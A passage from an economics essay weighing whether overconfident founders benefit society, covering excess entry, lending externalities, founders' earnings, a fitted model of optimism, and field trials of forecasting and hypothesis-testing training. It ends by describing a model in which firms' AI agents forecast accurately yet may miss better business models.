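A perfectly calibrated founder opens this pizzeria because she correctly expects to make $70 a day. Suppose an eleventh pizzeria would raise total sales only to 930. It would lose about $5 a day, so a calibrated founder stays out, but an overconfident one may open it anyway, and her rivals would then lose another $745 a day. In a market like this, the incentive to enter is already too strong, and overconfidence strengthens it further.

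The excess can be large. Mankiw and Whinston worked out a standard case in which demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and each firm chooses its output taking its rivals' output as given.

| Best number of firms | Number that enter | Loss, as a share of the market's potential gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 13 | 5.2% |
| 8 | 26 | 3.8% |

All the founders in this table are calibrated. The loss becomes proportionally smaller as the market grows, even though the number of surplus firms rises, because setting up one more firm costs little compared with the size of a large market.

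Rivals' complaints overstate the harm if entry also lowers prices. If the tenth pizzeria had forced everyone to charge 50 cents less, the other nine would have lost a further $414 a day on the 828 pizzas they still sold, but their customers would have gained the same amount. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026) makes the general point that the social cost of business stealing is rivals' lost sales multiplied by their margins. The fall in rivals' profits isn't a reliable measure of that cost because it also includes transfers to or from other people.

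Mankiw and Whinston also describe cases with too few firms. In a town with one pizzeria, a second might start a price war that left neither with any margin to recover its set-up costs. A calibrated founder would foresee this and stay out. The town would then keep paying monopoly prices, losing up to about 25% of the market's potential gain. An overconfident founder who opened the second pizzeria would lose money, but her neighbours would get cheaper pizza, and society could gain overall.

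Variety can also reverse the result. A restaurant that serves something new is worth more to some customers than they pay, and its owner can't collect the difference. This gain works against business stealing, and either can be larger. Under one common set of assumptions about how customers value variety, the gain from variety is always larger and too few firms enter.

Some entrants bring customers to their rivals. A street with six restaurants may attract diners who would not have made the trip for two. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, show that when entry increases other firms' business, too few firms enter. A town can partly check whether this is happening by comparing sales at a street's existing restaurants before and after a new one opens.

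### When lenders and careful borrowers pay

Nye's argument assumes that overconfident founders risk their own resources. Many founders borrow, and then part of the loss falls on somebody else.

Suppose 100 founders each want to borrow $100,000. Eighty are realists with a 90% chance of repaying. The other 20 believe their chance is also 90%, but it is 50%. The lender can't tell them apart, recovers nothing from a failure and has no other costs.

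If the lender doesn't know about the optimists, it asks every borrower to repay $111,111, which would cover its losses if all of them were realists. It then expects to lose about $889,000 on the optimists. If it knows how many optimists there are but not who they are, it has to ask everyone for about $121,950. The realists then cover the lender's losses on the optimists, at an average cost of almost $9,800 each.

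Some good businesses may never open as a result. A realist whose restaurant would bring in $115,000 if it succeeded would borrow and open at the lower price but not at the higher one. Overconfident entrants can therefore replace calibrated ones instead of adding to them, a possibility missing from the argument for more lucky fools.

Realists can try to show that their businesses are likely to succeed by investing their own savings, since someone who expected to fail would be reluctant to do so. But optimists also expect to succeed and will invest their savings too, so lenders and investors learn less from an entrepreneur's stake about whether her business is likely to succeed.

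Coelho, de Meza and Reyniers (2004) argue that biases like overconfidence may be the largest source of inefficiency in the economy. They think standard theory implies that governments should tax finance for start-ups, but they recommend only that governments withdraw existing subsidies. They also doubt that accurate information would solve the problem, because their experiments suggested that people may not learn from it.

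Coelho and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from the ten-founder example, in which the public should pay for the first trial. Both conclusions can be right for different businesses, because the main spillover in the ten-founder example is a lesson that nine other people can use, while Coelho and colleagues consider businesses whose main spillover is a loss to lenders or other borrowers. Their argument is stronger for ordinary start-ups that borrow heavily, since those impose losses on lenders and teach other founders very little.

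### A tenth pizzeria and a new kind of restaurant

How useful a lesson is depends on how many people can act on it. In the ten-founder example, let *k* be the number of founders, including the first, for whom a good new trade has room. The expected total with a trial becomes

(10 + *k*)*p* + 9(1 − *p*)

and the trial benefits the group when *p* is above 1/(*k* + 1). With room for all ten, the threshold is 1 in 11, as before. With room for three, it rises to 1 in 4. If there is room only for the first founder, it is 1 in 2, which is the same as her own threshold, so a calibrated founder already makes the right choice for the group.

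A tenth pizzeria is close to this last case. People already know that pizza sells in the district, so the new restaurant mainly tests whether one more owner can run a pizzeria well. The result is of little use to anyone else, and the $720 a day that the restaurant takes from its rivals is a real cost. Overconfidence is harmful here unless the tenth pizzeria differs enough from the other nine for customers to value the variety.

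The first Ethiopian restaurant in a town is a better candidate. If it succeeds, others can copy it, and diners gain a new choice. But even this trial isn't always worthwhile. Suppose the town has room for three such restaurants and each earns 2, of which 0.5 comes out of existing restaurants' profits. A success then raises the total to only 11.5, and the trial is worth making only if its chance of success is above 40%. At 30%, the expected total falls from 10 to 9.75. If diners at each new restaurant also gain 0.5 beyond what they pay, the threshold returns to 25%, and a trial with a 30% chance is worthwhile again.

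Businesses can learn as much from someone else's new location as from a new menu. Caplin and Leahy (1998), in *Miracle on Sixth Avenue*, studied lower Sixth Avenue in New York, which was underused for a long time and then revived quickly. They show that a model in which businesses learn from one another's experience can explain both the long wait and the sudden change. Nobody learns whether customers would come until a business opens there, and once a few do well, others follow. An overconfident first tenant could have shortened the wait. A landlord who owned much of the street could also have shortened it by offering the first tenant cheap rent, and would have had a reason to do so because the landlord would profit from later tenants' rents.

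However, overconfident founders may be more likely to open the pizzeria because it looks easier to run, just as the quizzes that looked easy drew the most entrants in the laboratory. Bank lending may also push founders toward pizzerias. A bank can check how often local pizzerias repay their loans but has no such record for Ethiopian restaurants, so it may lend more readily to the tenth pizzeria and leave the founder with the new idea to rely on her savings.

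## Earnings, innovation and economy-wide estimates

Step 4 of the argument requires other people to gain more from overconfident founders than the founders lose. The typical business owner earns less than a comparable employee, and optimistic founders seem to earn less than other founders. But owners' average income is higher than employees', because a minority earn very high incomes. Economists know much less about what the public gains.

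### The typical owner and the average owner

The best-known evidence that founders lose income is Hamilton's *Does entrepreneurship pay?* (2000), which compared the earnings of American business owners and employees. After ten years in business, the median owner earned 35% less than she would have in a job. Owners started on lower earnings, and their earnings grew more slowly. The gap was similar across industries and three measures of earnings, and Hamilton found that it was not explained by less able employees becoming owners. He left out employees' fringe benefits, and including them would have made the gap larger.

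A median doesn't show how much the highest earners make. Surveys reach few of them, so Bhandari, Kass and colleagues (2024) used American tax and Social Security records in *On the Nature of Entrepreneurship*. Their main sample covers 80 million people from 2000 to 2015.

| Annual income, in 2012 dollars | Self-employed | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $5,900 | $14,000 |
| Median | $29,000 | $41,400 |
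| 75th percentile | $78,400 | $65,300 |
| 90th percentile | $193,300 | $100,100 |
| Mean | $88,600 | $56,400 |

The median self-employed person earned 30% less than the median employee, which is close to Hamilton's figure, but mean earnings were 57% higher among the self-employed. Bhandari and colleagues also matched people by sex, education, skills and other characteristics. Among those who spent at least 12 of the 16 years in self-employment, 57% earned less than similar employees, and together they received 16% of the group's income.

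These averages count against Nye's claim that founders as a group lose money, at least for American business owners in general. The claim could still be true of restaurateurs, because profits in other industries could mask their losses in the average. Accommodation and food account for under 4% of the self-employed in the tax data, compared with 22% for professional services and health care.

Bhandari and colleagues also estimate that by age 55 people with substantial experience of self-employment earn $134,000 a year, compared with $79,000 for similar people who mainly worked as employees. This comparison leaves many failures out of the self-employed group, because somebody who ran a restaurant for three years and spent the other 13 in a job counts as an employee.

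### Returns on the owner's savings

Part of an owner's income is a return on the savings she has invested. In *The Returns to Entrepreneurial Investment*, Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen (2002) estimated this return after subtracting the value of owners' work. On average, private companies in the United States returned no more than shares on the stock market.

Equal returns are a poor deal for business owners because they take more risk than shareholders. A shareholder can spread her money over hundreds of companies, while households that own private businesses hold more than 70% of their private business investment in a single company, which they help to run. Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen suggest that an investor would need an annual return roughly 10 percentage points higher to accept this risk. They also estimate that a founder has about a 10% chance of losing her whole investment within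 ten years. About 66% of firms close in that time, and about 15% of those closures leave creditors unpaid, which probably means the owner lost all she had invested. Many of the other closures cost owners part of their money.

The finding depends partly on the period studied, mainly 1989 to 1998, when the stock market did well. Dell'Era, Opromolla and Santos-Pinto's *Can Optimism Solve the Entrepreneurial Earnings Puzzle?* cites later work by Kartashova, who found that the puzzle disappears when the data run to 2010. Restaurants and bars also made up less than 3% of the value of private companies, so their returns could have been much worse without changing the average much.

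Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen discuss overoptimism as one of five possible reasons people invest anyway. The others are tolerance of risk, financial perks, enjoyment of the work and a taste for long shots. They do not estimate how much each contributes.

### Hidden income, independence and the way back to a job

Some of the earnings gap may reflect business owners underreporting their income. Dell'Era and colleagues cite a British estimate that households with a business owner understate their income by 35%. At that rate, an owner who earns $100,000 would report $65,000 and appear to earn 35% less than an employee on $100,000. If the owners in Hamilton's data underreported by as much, that would account for the whole gap.

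American tax audits imply that sole proprietors and partners hide even more, at 46% of their true income. But people may be franker in surveys such as the one Hamilton used. Bhandari and colleagues cite a study that matched survey answers to tax returns and found that owners of unincorporated businesses reported 50% more income in the survey than on their returns. Hidden income could therefore explain the whole median gap in the tax records, but its effect on Hamilton's estimate is less certain. *The Unobserved Returns to Entrepreneurship* adds that owners can reward themselves in ways other than reported income, which are also hard to measure in surveys.

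Other owners knowingly give up income for independence. In a 1992 census survey cited by Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen, over 21% of owners said their main reason for starting was to be their own boss. Bhandari and colleagues see a smaller role for such motives, because the owners who earn less than matched employees receive little of the total income. That is a good reason to discount these motives when explaining where business income comes from, but a weaker one when explaining how many people open restaurants, because a count of founders gives a café owner earning $25,000 the same weight as a surgeon with her own practice.

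A third reply is that a business can be worth trying even if it will probably pay badly, because the founder can go back to a job. *Self-Employment as a Career Investment* (2025) attributes this emphasis on experimentation to Manso (2016). *Self-Employment Dynamics and the Returns to Entrepreneurship* (Dillon and Stanton, 2017) finds that moves between self-employment and paid work are common, and points out that the option to return makes self-employment worth more over a lifetime than one year's earnings suggest.

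The option can matter a great deal. Suppose a woman's job pays $40,000 a year and she has ten working years left. A restaurant would pay her $80,000 a year if it succeeded and $20,000 if it didn't, and she would find out which after one year. Let *p* be the chance of success.

- If she could never go back, the restaurant would be the better choice only when *p* was above 1 in 3.
- If she can return to her old job after a year, her expected income in thousands of dollars is 20 + 60*p* in the first year and 40 + 40*p* in each of the other nine. The total is 380 + 420*p*, compared with 400 if she never leaves her job. Trying is worthwhile when *p* is above 1 in 21, or just under 5%.
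- If the attempt also costs her $50,000 in savings that she can't recover, the threshold rises to 1 in 6.

A calibrated founder could therefore accept very long odds, which weakens step 5. The example also suggests that making it easier to return to work would encourage trials without misleading anyone.

The option explains low earnings in the early years better than low earnings after ten years. By then owners should know how their businesses are doing, and those who could earn more elsewhere would have left if they cared only about money. Hamilton's owners must have had some other reason to stay, such as independence, hidden income or a belief that business was about to improve.

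### Optimists' earnings

To find out whether optimism is part of the explanation, researchers need to measure it before people start their businesses. Dawson, de Meza and colleagues (2019) did this in *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, using a British survey of the same people, repeated every year from 1991 to 2008. Respondents said whether they expected to be better off, worse off or about the same in a year's time, and the next year they said how things had turned out. Expecting to be better off and ending up worse off scored +2, and the reverse scored −2.

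Dawson and colleagues adjusted each person's scores for age, family circumstances and other characteristics, and averaged them over several years to measure optimism. The sample included 618 employees who later started businesses and 7,367 who stayed in jobs. The researchers left out the year before each future founder made the switch, because an unexpected job loss in that year might have made a reasonable forecast look optimistic.

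They then compared earnings in later years, adjusting for what each person had earned as an employee. Founders with above-average optimism earned about 30% less than other founders. An increase of one standard deviation in optimism was associated with earning £283 less a month, about a fifth of founders' average earnings. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about £1 to £564. When they analysed founders and employees together, the estimate for founders was £239 less a month, with an interval from about £66 to £413.

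Among people who stayed in jobs, optimists went on to earn £48 a month more. Dawson and colleagues think this reflects luck, because someone who has an unusually bad year looks optimistic on this measure and then recovers. The same distortion should affect founders, so it may hide some of the harm optimism does to them.

Optimists were also more likely to start a business: an increase of one standard deviation in optimism raised the chance by 1.3 percentage points, in a sample where 7.6% of people did so. This is better evidence for step 3 than a survey of owners who have already committed themselves. But future founders were on average only an eighth of a standard deviation more optimistic than people who stayed in jobs, so optimism is probably a minor influence on who starts a business. The survey asked about personal finances in general, so the answers may be a poor measure of how people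 rate their own ability to run a firm.

Optimists may earn less because they accept worse opportunities or because they run their businesses badly. Dawson and colleagues favour the first explanation. They argue that if bad decisions were the cause, realists should earn more than both pessimists and optimists, but they found no sign of this pattern. However, their sample of 618 founders could easily have been too small to detect it.

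Dawson and de Meza, in *Why optimism and entrepreneurship are not always a good mix for business*, go further and suggest that the optimists would have been better off staying in their jobs. But they compare more optimistic founders with less optimistic ones, so they don't directly measure what any founder gave up by leaving a job. Their conclusion that too many people start businesses applies only "as far as private returns are concerned", which leaves open whether the public gains.

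### Patents, small firms and turnover

Some evidence of a public benefit comes from Galasso and Simcoe (2011), who studied chief executives of large, publicly traded American firms between 1980 and 1994. They inferred overconfidence from how executives handled their stock options. An executive who keeps options she could profitably cash in, although much of her wealth already depends on the company, apparently expects the share price to keep rising.

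According to the abstract quoted in *Overconfident Innovation*, a post on Overcoming Bias, firms with overconfident chief executives produced more patents, with each patent weighted by how often later patents cited it. The link was stronger in more competitive industries. It also appeared within the same firm over time, so permanent differences between firms don't fully explain it.

Citations are a rough sign of spillovers, because they suggest that other inventors used the idea. But the patent count doesn't include what the firms spent on failed research, so it can't show that the extra innovation was worth its cost. An executive might also keep her stock options because she knows her company's laboratories are about to produce something valuable. Good prospects would then explain both the apparent overconfidence and the patents.

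The finding is even weaker evidence about restaurants. A chief executive of a listed company has usually risen through years of competition for senior jobs. She spends shareholders' money, can spread the risk over many projects, and has engineers who can tell her when an idea won't work. A restaurateur usually hasn't gone through such selection, risks her own savings on one project, and has nothing to patent. The study also concerns what existing firms do, while step 3 is about whether new ones open.

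According to Dawson and colleagues, Hurst and Pugsley found that most businesses start small, stay small and don't innovate, which suits owners who mainly want autonomy. Hurst and Pugsley conclude that such firms create few benefits for other people and don't deserve subsidies. If so, overconfidence that leads to more of these firms will rarely produce the large successes that Nye's argument depends on.

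New firms can still benefit the public without inventing anything, by replacing worse ones. Suppose a town has 100 restaurants of equal size that serve an average of 20 meals a day per worker. The ten worst, which serve 14, close, and ten newcomers open. Five of the newcomers serve 24 and five serve 8. The town's average rises to 20.2, and when the five weak newcomers close, it reaches 20.8. This resembles Taleb's account of how failures improve a town's food. But the average leaves out what the five failed founders spent on kitchens and leases, so higher productivity among the survivors doesn't prove that all ten openings were worthwhile.

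### A fitted model of an economy with optimists

Dell'Era and colleagues have estimated what optimism costs a whole economy. They built a fitted model, which is an economic model with parameters set to match real data, in this case mostly British. It works as follows:

1. Everyone has some ability *θ* at running a firm, and chooses between founding one and working for a wage. If everyone is realistic, the ablest 3.3% become founders.
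2. About 42% of people are optimists, who think their ability is 1.66 times what it really is. An optimist therefore founds a firm when her true ability is only 60% of what a realist would require.
3. Less able optimists take the place of abler realists, who become employees.
4. Optimists hire for the firm they think they can run. In the model, the number of workers a founder hires is proportional to her believed ability raised to the power 2.45. An optimist therefore hires about 3.5 times as many workers as a realist of the same ability, and rents 3.5 times as much capital.
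5. This extra demand pushes up wages and the cost of capital, which persuades still more realists to stay in jobs.
6. Output falls, because people who are worse at running firms control too many of the economy's workers and machines.

The table gives the UK estimates, in the model's own units.

| | Without optimists | With optimists | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 6.02 | 5.74 | −4.6% |
| Wage | 2.54 | 3.40 | +33.9% |
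| Rental cost of capital | 0.080 | 0.107 | +33.9% |
| Employees' average income | 3.65 | 4.88 | +33.9% |
| Founders' average income | 74.77 | 30.73 | −58.9% |

In this model founders lose and other people gain, as Nye supposed, but employees' higher incomes make up for only about 81% of what founders lose. The rest is lost output. The gain to employees also depends on the model's setup. When Dell'Era and colleagues added a corporate sector alongside the founders' firms, output still fell by a similar amount, but employees' incomes didn't change.

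The exact figures depend heavily on step 4. An optimist's revenue is only 60% of what she expects (1/1.66), while her workers and capital cost 59% of expected revenue. She therefore makes almost no profit, although she expected to keep 41% of that revenue. If optimists overrated themselves by a factor above 1.69 instead of 1.66, all of them would make a loss.

Real founders can change course. A restaurateur who expects to need ten waiters may hire three and wait to see how many customers come. In the American business applications that Dinlersoz and Ma studied, many people who expected to hire never did. Founders like these overestimate how many people they will hire, but they don't tie up the workers and capital that account for much of the loss in the model.

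Output relative to an economy of realists is

(1 − *λ* + *λγ*^(*ρ* − 1)) / (1 − *λ* + *λγ*^*ρ*)^(1 − 1/*ρ*)

Here *λ* is the share of optimists, *γ* is the factor by which they overrate themselves, and *ρ*, about 2.54, describes how ability varies between people. With *λ* at 0.418 and *γ* at 1.66, the result is 0.954, which corresponds to the 4.6% loss. If optimists overrated themselves by 33% instead of 66%, the loss would shrink by about two-thirds, to about 1.5%. Field trials that only partly correct founders' beliefs could therefore still matter.

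The data behind these two parameters are rather thin. The 1.66 comes from Cassar's finding that 62% of new American founders overestimated their first-year sales. The share of optimists comes from a British survey in which 72% of the self-employed with staff expected their business prospects to improve over the next year. Dell'Era and colleagues count all of them as optimists, though they acknowledge that some may have had good reason for hope, for example during a boom.

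The model also fits founders' incomes badly. It predicts that founders earn 6.3 times as much as employees, or 20.5 times as much if optimists are left out. In the British data, owners with staff earned only 4% more than employees. Dell'Era and colleagues say that optimism explains more than half of the puzzle, but the model still overstates founders' relative income sixfold, so it is a weak basis for a precise estimate of lost output.

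Another fitted model gives a much smaller loss. Dell'Era and colleagues cite Bachmann and Elstner (2015), who used a survey of German businesses to estimate that firms' biased expectations reduce welfare by at most the equivalent of 0.2% of consumption. Bachmann and Elstner's model includes pessimistic as well as optimistic firms, and it concerns how much labour and capital firms use, whereas much of the damage in the British model comes from the wrong people becoming founders.

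Neither estimate settles step 4. The model by Dell'Era and colleagues has no spillovers, so nobody learns from a failed restaurant, copies a successful one or enjoys a new kind of food. It covers a single period, so weak firms never close and founders never discover their true ability. It also leaves out effort, and Dell'Era and colleagues accept that if optimism made founders work harder, it could either raise or lower output.

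In the UK version of the model, optimism doesn't increase the number of founders, because each optimist who enters displaces a realist. This result follows from the mathematical form the researchers chose for the spread of ability. *A General Equilibrium Theory of Occupational Choice under Optimistic Beliefs* (Dell'Era, Opromolla and Santos-Pinto, 2018), which presents an earlier version for American manufacturing, uses a different form, and there optimism does add founders. The UK estimate therefore leaves out the extra market experiments that are central to the case for overconfidence.

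The model can be used to estimate roughly how large the missing spillovers would have to be to cancel the lost output. Optimistic founders make up about 2.4% of its population, and their firms have an average of 29 employees. Each founder would have to bring other people a net benefit worth about 3.4 workers' wages every year. A firm that opened up a new industry could easily do that, but a tenth pizzeria that takes most of its customers from the other nine almost certainly could not.

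## Field trials that try to correct founders' beliefs

Researchers have tried to improve founders' judgement by paying them for accurate forecasts, reminding them of past errors and teaching them to test their ideas. Payments and reminders changed forecasts only a little, but founders who learned to test an idea were more likely to abandon it. A natural experiment at Harvard suggests that advice from experienced classmates also prevents some ventures from starting, and that most of these would have failed.

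### Reminders and rewards

Business owners get constant feedback from their sales, so it is odd that overconfidence lasts. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, found a possible reason by studying managers who competed in repeated tournaments and learned their rank each time. The managers remembered their past results as better than they were, and this was linked to overconfidence about future results. If biased memory keeps people overconfident, reminding them of their actual results should make them less so.

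*Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent* (Yang, Gaulin and Seegert, 2022), a preliminary draft, reports a field trial with about 1,000 business owners in Utah. The median business was seven years old and had two employees and monthly revenue of $15,000. Each month from March 2021 to March 2022, owners forecast their revenue growth for the next four weeks and gave a range they were 80% sure would contain it. The researchers randomly assigned the owners to a control group, a group that received reminders, or a group that received reminders and a longer exercise in forming and testing hypotheses.

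In the control group, the median forecast was 3.8 percentage points too high and the average was about 2.2 points too high. The average miss, whether too high or too low, was about 29 points, so most of the error was noise, as in the sales forecasts that Bloom and colleagues studied. The control group also gave ranges that were too narrow, which is overprecision. When owners were asked to recall their last error, the median answer was zero.

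Owners in the reminder group saw their last forecast, their actual growth and the gap between them, and had to explain the gap before forecasting again. The reminders had no clear effect on overestimation, with an estimated increase of 0.4 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 2.0). This result rules out that they removed the whole average bias, but they could have removed half of it.

Yang and colleagues think that owners explained their errors away. They looked for owners who blamed outside causes for falling short of their forecasts even though the median firm in their industry had beaten its own. In the reminder group, these owners' forecasts were about 38 points more over-optimistic than other owners', while the control group showed no such link. However, much of this difference between the groups may come from the way blame was measured. Owners in the reminder group were responding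 to a shortfall that had really happened, while those in the control group were responding to one they remembered, and their memories were poor.

Paying for accuracy seems to work slightly better than reminders. Bloom and colleagues ran four trials among American firms and found that larger rewards for accuracy and better use of data led to modest improvements. According to a summary of an earlier version by Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, rewards reduced only bias, while showing owners their past sales reduced only noise and cut the mean squared error by 12.4%. Training in forecasting had almost no effect.

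If rewarding accuracy reduces bias, some of the optimism in surveys may come from careless answers. A founder deciding whether to risk her savings has much more at stake than a survey bonus, so surveys could overstate the bias in her decision.

### Forming and testing hypotheses in Utah

In the longer exercise, an owner described a belief about her business that others in the industry didn't share, and the obstacles it faced. She then proposed two plans, listed what would have to be true for each to work and said how she would check. The next month the researchers asked whether she had run a test.

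One furniture maker, for example, wondered whether too few customers knew about her, her prices were too high or she was making the wrong products. Facebook advertisements brought in little business. Discounts tripled her revenue from the discounted items, but she couldn't tell whether customers wanted lower prices or just liked a sale. Smaller, cheaper pieces sold consistently well, so she kept making them.

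Across the whole group, however, the exercise increased overestimation by 2.3 points, which roughly doubled the average bias. The increase was largest at first and faded over the year. Yang and colleagues suggest that asking owners for an unconventional belief made them trust their own ideas more. The exercise did reduce overprecision by about 15%.

Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that testing hypotheses reduces overestimation. They measured engagement by the length of owners' written answers, and estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in engagement with testing, relative to theory, cuts overestimation by 2.25 points, or about 60% of the control group's median bias.

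This estimate comes from the same experiment. Most of the questions were about theory, so owners who received the exercise wrote much more about theory than about tests, and their score for testing relative to theory was about one standard deviation lower than the control group's. The researchers divided the exercise's effect on overestimation (+2.3) by its effect on this score (about −1), which turns an increase into a reduction. The same method applied to the total amount written gives the opposite result, that more engagement raises overestimation by 1.3 points. To find out whether testing helps, the researchers would have had to assign some owners to do more of it than others.

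The profit results are also uncertain. Among owners who mainly wanted profit and growth, those who received the exercise earned about $101,000 a month more in profit than those in the control group. Nearly all of the difference came from firms that were already very profitable. But the exercise group as a whole started with average monthly revenue of $217,000, compared with $126,000 in the control group, so some of the difference in profit probably existed before the exercise. Yang and colleagues found no clear effect on profits across all firms, and they did not study whether the exercise led anyone to close.

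They also estimated how much owners lose by working longer hours because of overconfidence. The median owner thought that another hour of work would bring in about $3 more than her time was worth. After correcting for overestimation, Yang and colleagues estimated that it would bring in about $70 less. This calculation relies on strong assumptions, including that an extra hour earns as much as an average one. If it is roughly right, some owners are working long hours for very little, and their customers may benefit. More realistic owners might then work less without closing their businesses.

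### Training that led founders to abandon ideas

Arnaldo Camuffo, Alfonso Gambardella and others tried more intensive training with newer businesses. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020) reports their first trial, which gave ten sessions to the founders of 116 Italian start-ups. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (2024) combines that trial with three more, in Milan, Turin and London, covering 759 firms in total. About 18% of these firms were in food services. The London trial also included more established small firms.

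Founders in the treatment and control groups attended the same number of sessions and learned the same tools, including customer interviews, surveys and a one-page chart of a business model. The treatment group also learned to approach a business idea as a theory. They had to explain why it should create value for customers, derive predictions from it and test them. The control group could use the tools however they liked. Because both groups received training, the trials compare two kinds of training and don't show what happens without any.

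A London founder who sold consumer electronics had a theory that customers wanted their problem solved and didn't care about technical details. To test it, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices and others simply as products. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

Research assistants telephoned the founders about once a month, for up to 16 months in Italy and nine in London. Training in the scientific approach raised the share of founders who abandoned their project by 9.8 percentage points. Overall, 34% abandoned theirs, which implies about 39% of the treatment group and 29% of the control group if the groups were the same size. The effect was weak in the original trial but clearer in the combined sample.

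The training also affected how often founders made a major change to what they offered or whom they served, which the researchers call a radical pivot. Treated founders were more likely to pivot once or twice, and less likely to pivot more than twice or not at all. This result is less settled than the one on abandonment, because earlier findings conflict. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making: Large Scale Replication and Extension*, an earlier working paper on the same 759 firms, reported fewer pivots, while the 2020 trial reported more.

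Camuffo and colleagues suggest that trained founders give up more often because they are more aware of what could go wrong, and change direction in a more focused way because they are better at searching for good ideas. Coali, Gambardella and Novelli (2022) applied an economic model to data from two trials and inferred that trained founders valued their ideas more conservatively. This seems to conflict with the Utah result, where the exercise made forecasts more optimistic. But the Utah owners answered a monthly questionnaire about businesses they had typically run for years, while the start-up founders took a course with an instructor and were still deciding whether their ideas were good.

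Founders who become more cautious may not be better calibrated, since a founder who has merely become pessimistic will abandon good ideas along with bad ones. Camuffo and colleagues report that the treated firms earned more, counting those that had quit. This is some evidence that the founders didn't drop ideas indiscriminately, which should have lowered average revenue. But average revenue was only €15,753 and many firms had none, so a few successes could affect the comparison a great deal.

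Innovation Growth Lab's *"Confused" or "unimaginative"?* goes further and reports that the approach helps founders avoid both pursuing bad ideas and dropping good ones. But nobody knows what would have become of the abandoned projects, and 16 months is too short to judge an idea that needs five years to pay off, which is the kind of rare success Nye's argument depends on.

### Classmates who had already founded a business

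The founders in these trials already had a business or an idea for one. In *With a Little Help from My (Random) Friends*, Lerner and Malmendier (2013) studied people at an earlier stage, using records of 5,897 students who graduated from Harvard Business School between 1997 and 2004. The school divides each class into sections of 80 to 95 students, who take all their first-year courses together. A computer program assigns students partly at random and balances the sections by sex, ethnicity and other characteristics, but not by whether students have founded a business. On average, about 5% of a section had done so, and the share typically ranged from zero to 10%.

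When a section had two or three more former founders than average (one standard deviation), the share of their classmates who started businesses after graduating fell from 3.9% to 2.9%. Lerner and Malmendier found that the decline was entirely in unsuccessful ventures. They counted a venture as successful if it had gone public, sold for more than $5 million, or reached 50 employees or $5 million in annual revenue.

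Most of the fall would have come from unsuccessful ventures even if former founders had discouraged good and bad ventures at the same rate, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that better information removes only bad ventures. Only 13% of the graduates' ventures succeeded, so a starting rate of 3.9% consists of about 3.4 percentage points of unsuccessful ventures and 0.5 points of successful ones. If former founders had discouraged a quarter of each kind, the rate of unsuccessful ventures would have fallen by about 0.9 points and the rate of successful ones by only 0.1.

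Success rates are more informative. In sections with more former founders than the median, 18.0% of the new founders succeeded, compared with 7.5% in the other sections. This suggests that the students who went ahead in the first group had better ideas, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 17% of the time.

Lerner and Malmendier think former founders helped by pointing out flaws in particular plans. Their presence didn't change how many entrepreneurship courses their classmates took, and it made no difference whether their own businesses had succeeded. Entry rates also varied less among sections with many former founders, perhaps because one person who can spot the flaw in a plan is enough. The study has no record of these conversations or of students' beliefs about their chances, so it can't show that the advice worked by reducing overconfidence.

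Only 26 graduates, at 19 firms, met the standard for success. One firm was athenahealth, valued at $3.2 billion on the stock market in 2012. There are too few successes to determine whether a sensible classmate ever talked someone out of founding another company like it.

### Fewer ideas or less time on bad ones

Founders who abandon ideas sooner can try more of them. A founder who spends a year on one hopeless plan could have tested three plans for four months each. Better judgement would then lead to more ideas being tried and fewer long, expensive failures. The trials by Camuffo and colleagues partly fit this pattern, since treated founders were more likely to change direction once or twice. But the main outcomes don't include what founders did after they quit. The economy may have lost some experimentation if they took jobs, but it lost little if they started something else.

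The public also learns less when a founder tests an idea privately than when she opens a business. In the ten-founder example, the other nine learned from one trial because everyone could see the result. If a woman interviews 40 people, learns that nobody in her town wants Ethiopian food and drops the idea, she saves her money, but the next person with the same idea will have to repeat the interviews. Repeating them still costs much less than opening a second restaurant that fails.

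None of these studies measured spillovers. Trained founders may have raised their revenue by taking sales from rivals, in which case the increase overstates the gain to society. The trials also recruited people who wanted training or had agreed to a long survey, and they may respond differently from other founders.

More information before entry doesn't always make people more realistic. Simon and Kim, in *Two sources of overconfidence*, studied people who were considering a venture and then received evidence against their beliefs. Those who had become overconfident by deliberately gathering information were less willing to correct their mistakes than others who were equally overconfident. According to SSES's *Overconfidence in Entrepreneurship Students*, introductory courses can also increase overconfidence, especially among men.

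None of these trials told would-be founders their true odds and then recorded who opened a business, which would be the most direct test of step 3. Such a trial could measure the effect on entry fairly easily, but the effect on successful entry would be much harder to detect. At the rates in the Harvard study, about five people in 1,000 start a successful venture. Researchers would need roughly 40,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of a quarter in that number at the usual 5% significance level.

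## A model of firms that delegate strategy to well-calibrated AI

In the field trials, founders still made the final decision. If well-calibrated AI systems made it instead, the economy would be less dynamic, according to step 5 of the argument. Pietinalho, Luoma and Statler express a similar fear in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They follow the economist Edmund Phelps in arguing that nobody can work out from existing data what will be genuinely new, so people can't simply hand innovation over to AI.

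Neshenko and Ryall (2026) formalize this fear in *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (Strategy Science). In their model, firms' AI systems learn to forecast the results of their own choices almost perfectly, but may never try options that would have done better. The model proves that accurate forecasts and missed opportunities can coexist, but not that accurate beliefs cause the missed opportunities, which step 5 requires.

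### How the AI chooses

A fixed number of firms compete period after period. Each has its own AI agent and always follows its recommendation. The agent works like this:

1. It has a finite catalogue of every business model it could assemble from the resources and activities it knows about. There may be trillions.
2. It also has a list of outcomes it can record, such as market share or rivals' profits, and a set of theories about which business models lead to which outcomes. It starts by giving every theory some probability.
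3. Each period it forecasts the cash flow from every business model over a limited number of periods, *T*, and recommends the one with the highest discounted total.
4. The firm adopts that business model. The agent records the outcome, updates the probabilities of its theories by Bayes' rule and forecasts again. It never observes what the other business models would have earned.

Neshenko and Ryall deliberately make the AI's task easy. They assume that one of its theories is true and that the link between business models and outcomes never changes, so customers' tastes stay the same.

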